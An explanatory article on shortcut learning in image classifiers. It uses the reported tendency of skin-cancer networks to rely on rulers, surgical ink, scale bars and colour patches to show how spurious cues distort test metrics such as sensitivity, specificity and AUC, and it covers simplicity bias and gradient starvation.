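# The ruler problem: machine-learning models that rely on spurious cues, and what this does to test results

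## What is the ruler problem?

In 2018, dermatology researchers reported that a program for recognising skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph showed a ruler beside it. In the program's training photographs, rulers appeared more often next to malignant lesions than next to harmless ones. A ruler has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancer, so a program that relies on rulers will make errors wherever people use them differently.

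The story comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a letter by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues on the promise and pitfalls of automated skin diagnosis. The letter's claim was that a ruler in the image made the network more likely to answer "malignant". Such a network may still base most of its answer on the lesion. A later account makes a much stronger claim. According to Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, the network was "looking for the presence of a ruler", which would mean that it ignored the lesion altogether.

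"Ruler problem" is an informal name for what researchers mostly call "shortcut learning" or "spurious correlation". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many scattered failures under the first term and listed some older names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect".

### How a classifier learns, and how people score it

The program in the ruler story is a classifier: it takes an input, here a photograph, and puts it into one of a few categories, here malignant or benign. Nobody writes the rule for doing this. The builders collect thousands of photographs, each with a label that gives the diagnosis, and feed them to a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each photograph the network puts out a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score stands for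 a more likely cancer. The training procedure compares the score with the label, shifts the parameters slightly so that the score would have come out closer, and does this again and again over the whole collection. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

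Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ photographs, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's score, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the difference between score and label. The formula has no term for the lesion, so the network can use anything in the photograph that lowers the average penalty, whether the border of a mole or the centimetre marks next to it.

A network with enough parameters could reduce the penalty by memorising its training photographs, which would be useless for new patients. The builders therefore set some photographs aside, usually at random, as a held-out test set and try the finished network on them. This shows how well the network does on photographs it wasn't trained on, though they normally come from the same source as the training photographs.

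Six patients from such a test set might include three with cancer, whom the network scores at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy ones, whom it scores at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the classifier flags a patient. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three patients with cancer, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is two thirds. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, is also two thirds, because the healthy patient at 0.6 gets a false alarm. No threshold classifies all six patients correctly, because that healthy patient scores higher than the patient with cancer at 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 would catch all three cancers but keep the false alarm, while a threshold of 0.65 would remove the false alarm but still miss the cancer at 0.4.

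The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The six patients make nine pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An experienced reader of dermoscopic images, which show the skin under magnification, can reach 90% sensitivity and 59% specificity, according to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*. Such a reader would wrongly call 41 out of 100 harmless lesions malignant. In *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, a classifier that saw only photographs had a sensitivity of 78.9% and a specificity of 63.8% at a threshold of 0.5, with an AUC of 0.788. Another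 classifier in the same study was trained on clinical data alone and still reached an AUC of 0.688. An AUC well above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has examined a lesion, because AUC, like sensitivity and specificity, measures whether answers are right and not what they are based on.

### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the label in the available data but may not do so where the model is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue. It does well on the usual test but fails when the cue no longer correlates with the label. This sense of "shortcut" comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who wrote of "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

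The simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues has stars and moons in place of lesions. In every training image, either a star sat at the top right or bottom left, or a moon sat at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell the two apart and did well on new images with the same layout. When they put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules would have worked on the training images: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in those images singles out shape, though most people would say it was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on who is judging.

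A cue in the data is not yet a shortcut in the model. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, keeps these apart in its formal set-up. An attribute $a$ (say, "has a ruler") and a label $y$ (say, "malignant") form a spurious correlation if

$$P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$$

in the training data. If 20% of all lesions in a collection are malignant, but 40% of those with a ruler are, then the condition holds. The trained model may still rely on only some of the attributes that meet it, and finding out which ones takes a separate investigation of the model. Counting rulers in a dataset therefore cannot show that a classifier uses them.

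Taken alone, the inequality is also very broad. A ragged border raises the share of cancers too, and no dermatologist would call that spurious. A narrower definition appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which compares the situation in training with the situation in use. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and asks what the spurious part adds once the core part is known:

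$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in use}$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". For rulers, the first condition requires that, among lesions that look alike, those with a ruler are more often malignant in the training photographs. The second requires that they are no more often malignant where the classifier is used. Whether the second condition holds depends on how doctors take photographs there, so nobody can determine this by studying the training data.

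These definitions do not quite agree, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The informal definition is enough for most practical purposes.

### Clever Hans

The most famous example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to add, read and tell the date. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate tricks and found none. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled tests, which he reported in *Clever Hans* (1907, in English 1911). In one test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men knew the sum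 and asked again, he got 29 of 31. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 2 of 35 trials when he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 trials when he could. He was responding to movements so slight that the questioners did not know they were making them. They bent forward a little after asking, and their heads jerked up when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could then produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the horse's name because they see the same pattern in models. Hans did well as long as the questioner knew the answer, as questioners at an exhibition normally do, and did badly once Pfungst separated the answer from the cue.

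### Overfitting, leakage and adversarial examples

Held-out tests are meant to catch overfitting. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training photographs, or even memorises them, and so does badly on new photographs, even from the same clinic. Geirhos and colleagues describe progressively smaller sets of decision rules. Only some of all possible rules solve the training data, and only some of those also solve held-out data from the same source. Of the rules that remain, the intended rule still works when the data change in kind, while shortcuts fail. An overfitted rule fails the held-out test, but a rule that relies on rulers passes it, because the held-out photographs show rulers beside malignant lesions about as often as the training photographs do. Calling this overfitting to the whole collection can mislead, because more photographs from the same clinics usually reduce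 ordinary overfitting but would leave the link between rulers and cancer as strong as before.

Data leakage means that a model gets information in training that it will not have when it has to make a real prediction. An obvious example is a model that predicts yearly salary from a table that includes monthly salary. Leakage can also make a test unreliable. If a clinic took three photographs of each patient and the developers split the photographs at random into training and test data, many patients will appear in both, and the network can score well by recognising people it has already seen. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, discusses leakage and shortcut learning as related subjects with separate literatures, and counts records duplicated across the training and test data as leakage. Duplicates inflate the score even if every feature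 the model uses is sound.

Leakage and spurious cues overlap when the cue is a trace of the answer. Suppose a doctor lays down a ruler because she already suspects cancer, and the classifier is meant for people who photograph their own skin at home. The ruler then puts information about the doctor's judgement into the training data, which the classifier won't have at home. Many other spurious cues involve no leakage. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Every photograph has a background, in training and in use, and the background contains no later knowledge about the label. The networks fail because the background no longer matches the label as it did in training.

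An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model, often by changes too small for a person to see. The rulers were not placed next to lesions to fool a classifier, and a shortcut can fail on an ordinary, unaltered photograph. But Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, since the invisible changes act on patterns that do predict the label in the training data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes a "robustness perspective" that counts any feature as a shortcut if it breaks under such an attack. The ruler fits this view poorly, because it is a large, visible object and a second photograph of the same lesion without it is enough to expose a classifier's dependence on it.

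## Did skin-cancer classifiers really go by the ruler?

The classifier in the story came from Stanford University. Esteva, Kuprel, Novoa and colleagues described it in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (*Nature*, February 2017). According to Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, they had gathered nearly 130,000 images from the internet and Stanford's own databases, covering more than 2,000 diseases. They showed 300 images to 21 board-certified dermatologists, and the network did about as well as the doctors. Its AUC was at least 0.91 in each of three tasks, on images of biopsy-confirmed cases not used in training. Most earlier studies had used dermoscopic images, which doctors take from a fixed distance under similar light. The Stanford team also used ordinary clinical photographs, taken from many distances and angles.

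Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who co-wrote the paper, brought up the rulers in the same article. He said that with a ruler in the image the algorithm is "more likely to call it cancer", because the images with rulers in the team's dataset were more often malignant. He called this "just a small example" of the biases that a dataset can introduce. Novoa and Kuprel also co-wrote the 2018 letter by Narla and colleagues, a three-page reply to two other letters about automated diagnosis. So the claim comes from people who built the classifier and could examine it, but they made it in passing, in an interview and in a letter.

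Novoa gave no figure for the effect, and nobody seems to have published one since. "More likely" could mean that a ruler raises a typical mole's score from 0.30 to 0.32, which would hardly ever change a diagnosis, or from 0.30 to 0.90. It is also unclear how the team noticed the effect. They may have compared photographs with and without rulers, in which case the lesions differed too, or they may have covered the rulers and run the network again.

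### Was it a ruler detector?

In its shortest form, which Physics World's version comes close to, the story is that Stanford had built a ruler detector. That claim and Novoa's make different predictions. A pure ruler detector would give the same score to every lesion with a ruler, so among those lesions alone it would do no better than guessing. A network that merely adds something to the score for a ruler could still rank those lesions well. A pure ruler detector would also need very lopsided data to get a high AUC. If a share $t$ of the malignant images and a share $f$ of the benign images contain a ruler, then a rule that goes only by rulers has

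$$\text{AUC} = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}$$

with ties counting as half. To reach 0.91 in this way, rulers would have to appear in, say, 91% of the malignant images and only 9% of the benign ones. Novoa's remark that images with rulers were malignant more often "on average" would be an odd description of such data. The Stanford network almost certainly got most of its performance from somewhere else, though this leaves open how much rulers added.

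Even a modest effect could matter, because if a ruler in the photo raises a network's cancer score, the lack of one lowers it. Dermatology Times mentions a possible smartphone version that would let people photograph and screen their own lesions. Few of them would lay a ruler next to a mole, so such a network would tend to score their lesions too low and might miss cancers.

### Ink and scale bars on the same lesions

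Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of the Stanford network with and without rulers. Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg ran a similar test on a different classifier, using surgical skin-marking ink instead of rulers (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019). The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 nevi, which are harmless moles, and 23 melanomas), then drew on the skin with a gentian violet marker and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink. This is close to an ideal comparison, since the patient and the lesion stay the same and only the ink changes.

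*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) studied scale bars, which are much closer to a ruler. A scale bar is a printed line with measuring marks that some dermoscopes add to the image. Under the same trial registration as before, the team digitally placed six bars from different manufacturers on images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, whose network had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images.

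| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |
| No scale bar | 87.0% | 87.9% | 0.953 |
| Six scale bars | 87.0% to 95.7% | 0% to 43.9% with four of the bars | 0.520 to 0.848 with two of the bars |

Of the 107 nevi, the network wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with ink. After cropping it flagged only 3, fewer than in the original photographs, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. It also changed how much of the picture the lesion filled and removed whatever else lay near the edge, so the cropped images isolate the effect of ink less cleanly than the two uncropped sets do. The small rise in sensitivity reflects one more detected melanoma, 23 instead of 22, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

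Press coverage of this result was also imprecise, although the paper gave exact numbers. Sutton (2019), in *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis*, wrote that ink increased the false-positive rate "to around 40%". The rate actually rose by about 38 percentage points, from 15.9% to 54.2%. The same article reports a specificity of 45.8%, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 54.2%.

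The scale bars worsened the network's performance more than the ink did. With the worst bar, specificity was 0%, so the network called all 107 nevi melanomas. Sensitivity was at most 95.7% with any bar, so the network still missed at least one melanoma in that condition. Only four of the six bars lowered specificity significantly, though all six serve the same purpose. A network that had learned to recognise rulers in general should respond to all of them in much the same way. This one seems more likely to have responded to details of particular bars, such as their colour, thickness or position.

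Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping ink and scale bars out of images meant for a skin-cancer classifier. But Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, consider it unrealistic to change the habits of every dermatologist.

### How specificity can collapse while AUC barely moves

Ink more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922. The effects differ because the number of false alarms depends on where the scores lie relative to a threshold, while AUC depends only on their order.

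The six patients from the earlier example show this. Suppose somebody draws on the skin of all six, and that ink multiplies the odds of cancer by five in the network's calculation. (A score of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Five times that is 5 to 4, or a score of 0.56.) The scores then change as follows:

| | Without ink | With ink |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.77 |
| Healthy | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.88, 0.68, 0.56 |

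At a threshold of 0.5, the network now flags everyone, and specificity falls from two thirds to zero. But the order of the six patients has not changed. The patient with cancer still scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is still 0.89.

In the ink experiment, the 23 melanomas and 107 nevi form 2,461 pairs. The drop in AUC from 0.969 to 0.922 means that the number of pairs the network put in the wrong order rose from about 76 to about 192. The ink therefore did not raise all scores equally, but most of the order remained intact. Two of the scale bars also disrupted the order, and an AUC of 0.520 is hardly better than guessing. This could happen if a bar pushed nearly all scores so close to 1 that the differences between lesions became tiny, or if it affected some lesions much more than others.

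When the AUC on marked images is high, raising the threshold might correct the decisions, but only if all patients have ink or somebody sorts the photographs first. In the six-patient example, a threshold of 0.83 would give the same decisions with ink as 0.5 gave without it. In a clinic, only some lesions will have ink. If only the three healthy patients have it, they score 0.88, 0.68 and 0.56, while the unmarked cancers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The patient with cancer now scores higher in only five of the nine pairs, and the AUC drops to 0.56. The Heidelberg figure of 0.922 compares marked nevi with marked melanomas, so it is weak evidence about a mixed set of photographs, where the harm to the ranking could be much greater.

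### Is the object a learned cue or just unfamiliar?

The Heidelberg experiments show that ink and scale bars changed the network's output, but not why. Winkler and colleagues suggested that skin markings may have been more common among the melanomas in the training images, which would make the ink a spurious cue of the kind that Novoa described. But a network can also give odd answers when an image contains an object that was rare or absent in the training data, even if nothing in that data linked the object to cancer.

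The network may also respond to surgical ink as if it were a symptom. Several colours within one mole, including blue, can be a warning sign of melanoma, and gentian violet leaves blue marks. A network that had correctly learned to look for blue areas might react to blue ink even if none of its training images contained marks from a surgeon's marker.

Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what was in the training data and, preferably, changing it. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) did both in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. They used images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a large public collection that much of the research in this field relies on. Some of the images show coloured patches, which are small oval charts for calibrating colour. Of the 21,804 images they downloaded, patches appeared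 in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The patches were therefore associated with harmless lesions, unlike Novoa's rulers, which were associated with malignant ones.

They trained one classifier on these images unaltered. They trained a second classifier of the same type after replacing the patches in the training images with artificial skin, using a program that fills gaps in pictures, so that it could not learn to connect patches with benign lesions. Then they made counterfactual edits to the test images, adding or removing the patch and leaving everything else unchanged. A score above 0.4 counted as malignant.

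| Edit to the test images | Original classifier | Classifier retrained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Remove patches from benign images: specificity | 0.999 → 0.788 | 0.999 → 0.993 |
| Add patches to malignant images: sensitivity | 0.886 → 0.191 | 0.839 → 0.512 |

Removing the patches gives the clearer result. Without them, the original classifier gave 99.7% of the benign images a higher cancer score, by 0.268 on average, and about a fifth crossed the threshold. The retrained classifier's scores hardly changed. The edited images show ordinary skin where the patch used to be, with no strange object that could confuse either network, so the difference between the two classifiers must come mostly from what they learned about patches. The original classifier still got 78.8% of these images right, so the patch was only part of its basis for calling them benign.

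Adding patches to malignant images has a larger effect but is harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues used 361 malignant images, after excluding those where the patch would overlap the lesion. The original classifier caught about 320 of these cancers before the edit and 69 after it. A shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because the retrained classifier, which had no patches in its training images, also went from about 303 to 185. To check whether the patches had simply covered something important, they filled the same areas with artificial skin and found no comparable drop. The retrained classifier probably did worse because the patches were unfamiliar to it, as they also suggest.

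Sensitivity fell by 0.695 for the original classifier and by 0.327 for the retrained one. If the effects of the two causes simply added up, nearly half of the original drop would have nothing to do with a learned link. They probably do not add up so neatly, because the original classifier had been trained on images with patches. Still, anyone who tested only the original classifier and attributed the whole drop to a learned shortcut could have been badly wrong about the size of the shortcut's effect.

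The retrained classifier is also an imperfect control. Its training images had artificial skin only where patches had been, and only benign images had patches, so it could have learned to treat traces of the filling as a new sign of a harmless lesion. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence of this. But when they filled random areas of images that never had patches, the retrained classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.868 to 0.793, while the original classifier's fell from 0.902 to 0.870. The larger drop might mean that the retrained classifier had learned to rely weakly on the filling.

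The direction of an error may not reveal its cause. Ink made the Heidelberg network mistake harmless lesions for melanoma, as one would expect if ink and melanoma went together in training. But a network confused by an unfamiliar feature may also err towards melanoma, as a study of dark corners suggests. Dark corners appear when the round lens of a dermoscope does not fill the rectangular photograph. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) used 6,126 images without dark corners for training and validation, half of them melanomas, and tested on 4,124 images that all had dark corners. They then trained further models on the same images with artificial dark corners added to both classes. This improved the results, especially the share of harmless lesions that the model correctly left unflagged. They concluded that the model had learned to ignore dark corners "rather than treating it as melanoma".

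The original model's training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned from them that dark corners go with melanoma. If the researchers' reading is right, an unfamiliar object can raise the melanoma score by itself. In the patch experiment, an unfamiliar object lowered the score. Since an inserted object can move the score in either direction without any learned link, a rise after adding ink or a scale bar does not show that the model has learned to associate either one with melanoma. The test photographs in the dark-corner experiment may have differed from the training photographs in other ways, such as the device or the size of the lesion, but adding artificial corners changed only the corners, and it helped.

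For the Heidelberg network, all of these explanations remain open. To decide between them, researchers would have to count the ink marks and scale bars in its training images for each diagnosis, and ideally retrain it with those objects removed or spread evenly across diagnoses. The answer hardly affects the practical warning, because a patient gets the same false alarm whatever its cause. But it does affect what the result can show about shortcuts, and how to fix the problem. If the object was unfamiliar to the network, the remedy is to add more examples of it to the training set, but if the network learned to link the object to a diagnosis, the remedy is to break that link.

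### Classifiers that work with the lesion hidden

A different kind of experiment removes the lesion and keeps its surroundings. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali, Valle and Avila covered the lesions in ISIC images with black boxes and found that networks could still tell melanomas from other lesions with an AUC of 0.774. When the boxes covered at least 70% of the image, the AUC was still 0.712. Something other than the lesion therefore seems to indicate the diagnosis in these images, perhaps rulers, ink or the marks of a particular camera.

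Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that a black box drawn around a lesion still shows how large the lesion is within the picture. To test how well size alone predicts melanoma, they used the share of the picture that the lesion fills as the melanoma score, without a neural network. This gave an AUC of 0.722 on public ISIC images, and using the share filled by a rectangle around the lesion gave 0.715. They conclude that the experiments with black boxes are not enough to prove that the ISIC archive has strong biases.

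Their objection explains much of the result but perhaps not all of it. With rectangles that cover at least 70% of the picture, size alone gave an AUC of 0.622, below the 0.712 that Bissoto and colleagues had reported for such rectangles. The gap could be due to the two teams' different selections of images, or the remaining strip of skin may have contained something informative.

It is also unclear whether the lesion's share of the picture is a legitimate feature. Large diameter is one of the classic signs of melanoma, but a small mole can fill a whole photograph if the camera is close enough. Bolelli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that doctors may find it hard to fit a whole malignant lesion into the frame. In support of their view, the same rule also worked on a private collection of 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena, with an AUC of 0.698, so the link between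 size in the frame and melanoma is not unique to the ISIC archive. It may not hold for photographs that patients take at home.

When the lesion is hidden, a network can use only the rest of the picture, so its success shows that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis. But a network given the whole picture may make little use of that information. Bolelli and colleagues tested whether their networks depended on the lesion's share of the picture by cropping or extending each picture until the lesion filled 80% of it. Such dependence should have made the AUC fall. Instead, it rose slightly for one network, from 0.967 to 0.972, and fell from 0.957 to 0.955 for the other.

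Bolelli and colleagues also trained networks on pictures in which they had removed other known signs of melanoma. The first network's AUC was 0.967. It fell to 0.945 when they made the lesions more symmetrical, 0.961 when they hid the borders, and 0.956 when they removed colour. When the network saw only a black-and-white silhouette, the AUC was 0.802. Even that overstates how useful the silhouette network was, because at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 6.6% of the melanomas, and at about 0.06 it caught 85% but wrongly flagged nearly half of the other lesions. Bolelli and colleagues take these results as evidence that the networks learn medically relevant features and can manage when one of them is missing. This is plausible, and a network that ignored the lesion would be unlikely to produce these results. But they never removed rulers or ink in these experiments, so the networks could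 have used rulers as well as the medical features.

Both networks did worse on the Modena images than on the ISIC images, with AUCs falling from 0.967 to 0.798 and from 0.957 to 0.787. Heavy reliance on rulers, ink or coloured patches could explain the drop, because only 7% of the Modena images show a ruler, 1.9% show ink and none have coloured patches. But the hospital's cameras, lighting and mix of diagnoses also differed from those of the ISIC images. Bolelli and colleagues list several such reasons for the drop, and their comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the scarcity of rulers, ink and patches.

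### What is known about rulers

Rulers are common enough in public training data to be a concern. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) marked the objects and shadows unrelated to the skin in the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 collection. They found ruler marks in 3,445 images (13.6%), ink in 621 (2.5%) and darkened edges or corners in 9,187 (36.3%). A neural network first marked the rulers and people corrected its output where necessary, so the ruler count depends partly on the network's accuracy.

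Wegley and colleagues do not break these numbers down by diagnosis, so they don't show whether rulers predict cancer in this collection. But their total limits how well a classifier could do using rulers alone. About a third of the ISIC 2019 images show melanoma or one of the other two main skin cancers. If every ruler lay beside one of these cancers, rulers would appear in about 41% of the malignant images and in no others, and the AUC would be about 0.70 by the formula above. A classifier that does much better than this on the same collection must be using something besides rulers.

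There is some evidence that ruler marks were linked to cancer in the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used, since Rieger and colleagues had noted that the marks were more frequent with malignant lesions. There is also a hint that a classifier learned this link. Nauta and colleagues had filled random ovals in test images with artificial skin, to make sure that the filling did no harm. Most scores stayed about the same, but a few cancer scores dropped by 0.2 or more, and in a small number of these cases the oval had covered ruler marks.

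This is the closest thing to a direct test of Novoa's claim on real rulers. The objects were in the original photographs, the edit removed them instead of inserting something strange, and the scores moved in the direction he described. But Nauta and colleagues came across these cases while checking something else. They did not remove the rulers from all images that had them, so their few striking examples cannot show the average effect of a ruler. They also found other large drops where the filling had covered part of the lesion or where they saw no clear reason.

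The evidence on rulers supports Novoa's original, modest statement better than its retellings. The Stanford classifier's developers reported that rulers made it more likely to answer "cancer", and a few later examples from another classifier are consistent with this. The experiments with scale bars show that a measuring mark can ruin the specificity of a product on the market, but not that the product learned this from its training data. It is still unknown how much a real ruler beside a real lesion changed the Stanford network's answers.

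## Why does training favour such a cue?

A ruler cannot make a lesion malignant, so the link between rulers and cancer must come from how people take and collect the photographs. A plausible explanation is that doctors measure the lesions that worry them. As a causal diagram, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

$$\text{disease} \rightarrow \text{appearance and history} \rightarrow \text{suspicion} \rightarrow \text{ruler}$$

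Another arrow runs from the disease to the label, since a biopsy of a malignant lesion normally gives the result "malignant". No arrow runs from the ruler to the disease or to the label. Rulers and malignant labels are correlated only because the disease leads to both. Nobody seems to have documented that this is why rulers appeared in the Stanford photographs, and the correlation could have arisen in other ways. For example, it would also appear if most of the malignant images came from hospitals that measure every lesion, whether or not a doctor finds it suspicious.

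The diagram also shows how a ruler can provide information that the visible lesion doesn't. If doctors judged only by what the photograph shows, a good enough network could get the same information from the lesion. But a doctor may also know that the mole has doubled in size since last year, which makes them more suspicious and so more likely to include a ruler. In photographs that people take at home, the arrow from suspicion to ruler is missing.

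### What a ruler is worth in the training data

Suppose a collection has 1,000 lesions, of which 300 are malignant, and rulers appear in 60% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones.

| | With ruler | Without ruler | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Benign | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Share malignant | 72% | 16% | 30% |

To combine the ruler with the look of the lesion, it is easiest to work with odds:

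$$\text{odds of cancer} = \text{odds from appearance} \times \frac{P(\text{ruler} \mid \text{malignant})}{P(\text{ruler} \mid \text{benign})}$$

The fraction is 0.60/0.10, so a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by 6. Without a ruler, the fraction is 0.40/0.90, which multiplies the odds by 0.44. If a lesion has a 10% chance of being cancer based on its appearance alone, the odds are 1 to 9. A ruler raises them to 6 to 9, a 40% chance, and the absence of a ruler lowers the chance to about 5%.

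This calculation assumes that the ruler and the appearance are independent given the label, meaning that among malignant lesions, and among benign ones, the most suspicious-looking are no more likely than the rest to have a ruler. This is false if doctors measure lesions because they look suspicious. The ruler then partly duplicates information already in the lesion's appearance, and the correct factor would usually be smaller than 6.

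Training rewards the network for making this adjustment. The usual penalty for a classifier is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. For a large number of lesions that all look like a 10% risk, a network that always predicts 10% has an average penalty of 0.325. If it predicts 40% with a ruler and 5% without, the average falls to 0.262, about a fifth lower. Training will therefore tend to make the network use the ruler, which improves its estimates for photographs from the same source.

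### Simplicity bias

So far, the network has relied on the ruler only as much as the training data justifies, but networks can rely on a cue more than that. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how "available" it is, meaning roughly how easily a network can pick it up. A model has a shortcut bias when it relies too much on a more available but less predictive feature at the expense of a more predictive one. The paper also reports that some changes in availability increased this bias in naturalistic image data.

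*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports experiments in which a low-level cue and a high-level cue predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured the low-level cue, probably because they learned it faster. When the researchers offered each cue separately, the networks needed by far the most passes through the training data to learn the symbols, a high-level cue, and fewer than 100 to learn each of the others. When the researchers introduced false patterns into the low-level cue, the networks began to use the high-level one as well.

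*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) repeated the comparison with photographs of faces. In the training images, ethnicity, gender and age all agreed with the label, so a network could use any one of them to predict it. The networks generally relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and age, and this order was consistent across different network designs. None of these cues fully explained the networks' perfect score on images where the cues agreed, which suggests that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

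*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) precisely defines how simple a feature is in artificial data. It counts the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone, and fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's axis, the boundary needs four pieces.

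Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with 50 such features, one simple feature with a single cut and 49 complex ones with five bands. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removed its information about the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but did not change when they shuffled all 49 complex ones. When the simple feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the bands, so they were large enough to learn them.

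The same happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or a truck in the other, and the 0 always appeared with a car. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

In these tests the complex features were no better than the simple one, so ignoring them did not lower the network's accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues blurred the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature still gave 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. The same networks would have scored 100% if that feature had been absent, which makes this the clearest case of a cue with more influence than its predictive value warrants.

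A theorem in the same paper covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a single-cut feature and a three-band feature that each predict the label perfectly. After training, the weights on the single-cut feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the three-band feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature have barely moved from their random starting values.

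It is less clear how far this applies to photographs of skin. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features are simple. A ruler, with its straight edge and regular marks, may well be simpler than the border of a melanoma, but nobody can count the cuts that either requires. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier researchers used semi-synthetic images because they lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their paper offers one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

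### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is an account of why a network stops learning other features after it has learned the one favoured by simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a more general theory.

Training favours such a cue because of how the cross-entropy loss works. At each step, every training image pushes the network's raw score towards the right answer. The size of the push is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that answer. At a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.5. If the network learns to use the ruler first, and the ruler alone leads it to give a malignant image a 0.95 probability of being malignant, that image's push is only 0.05. At 0.99, it is 0.01. The image then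 contributes almost nothing to learning its other features, such as a ragged border.

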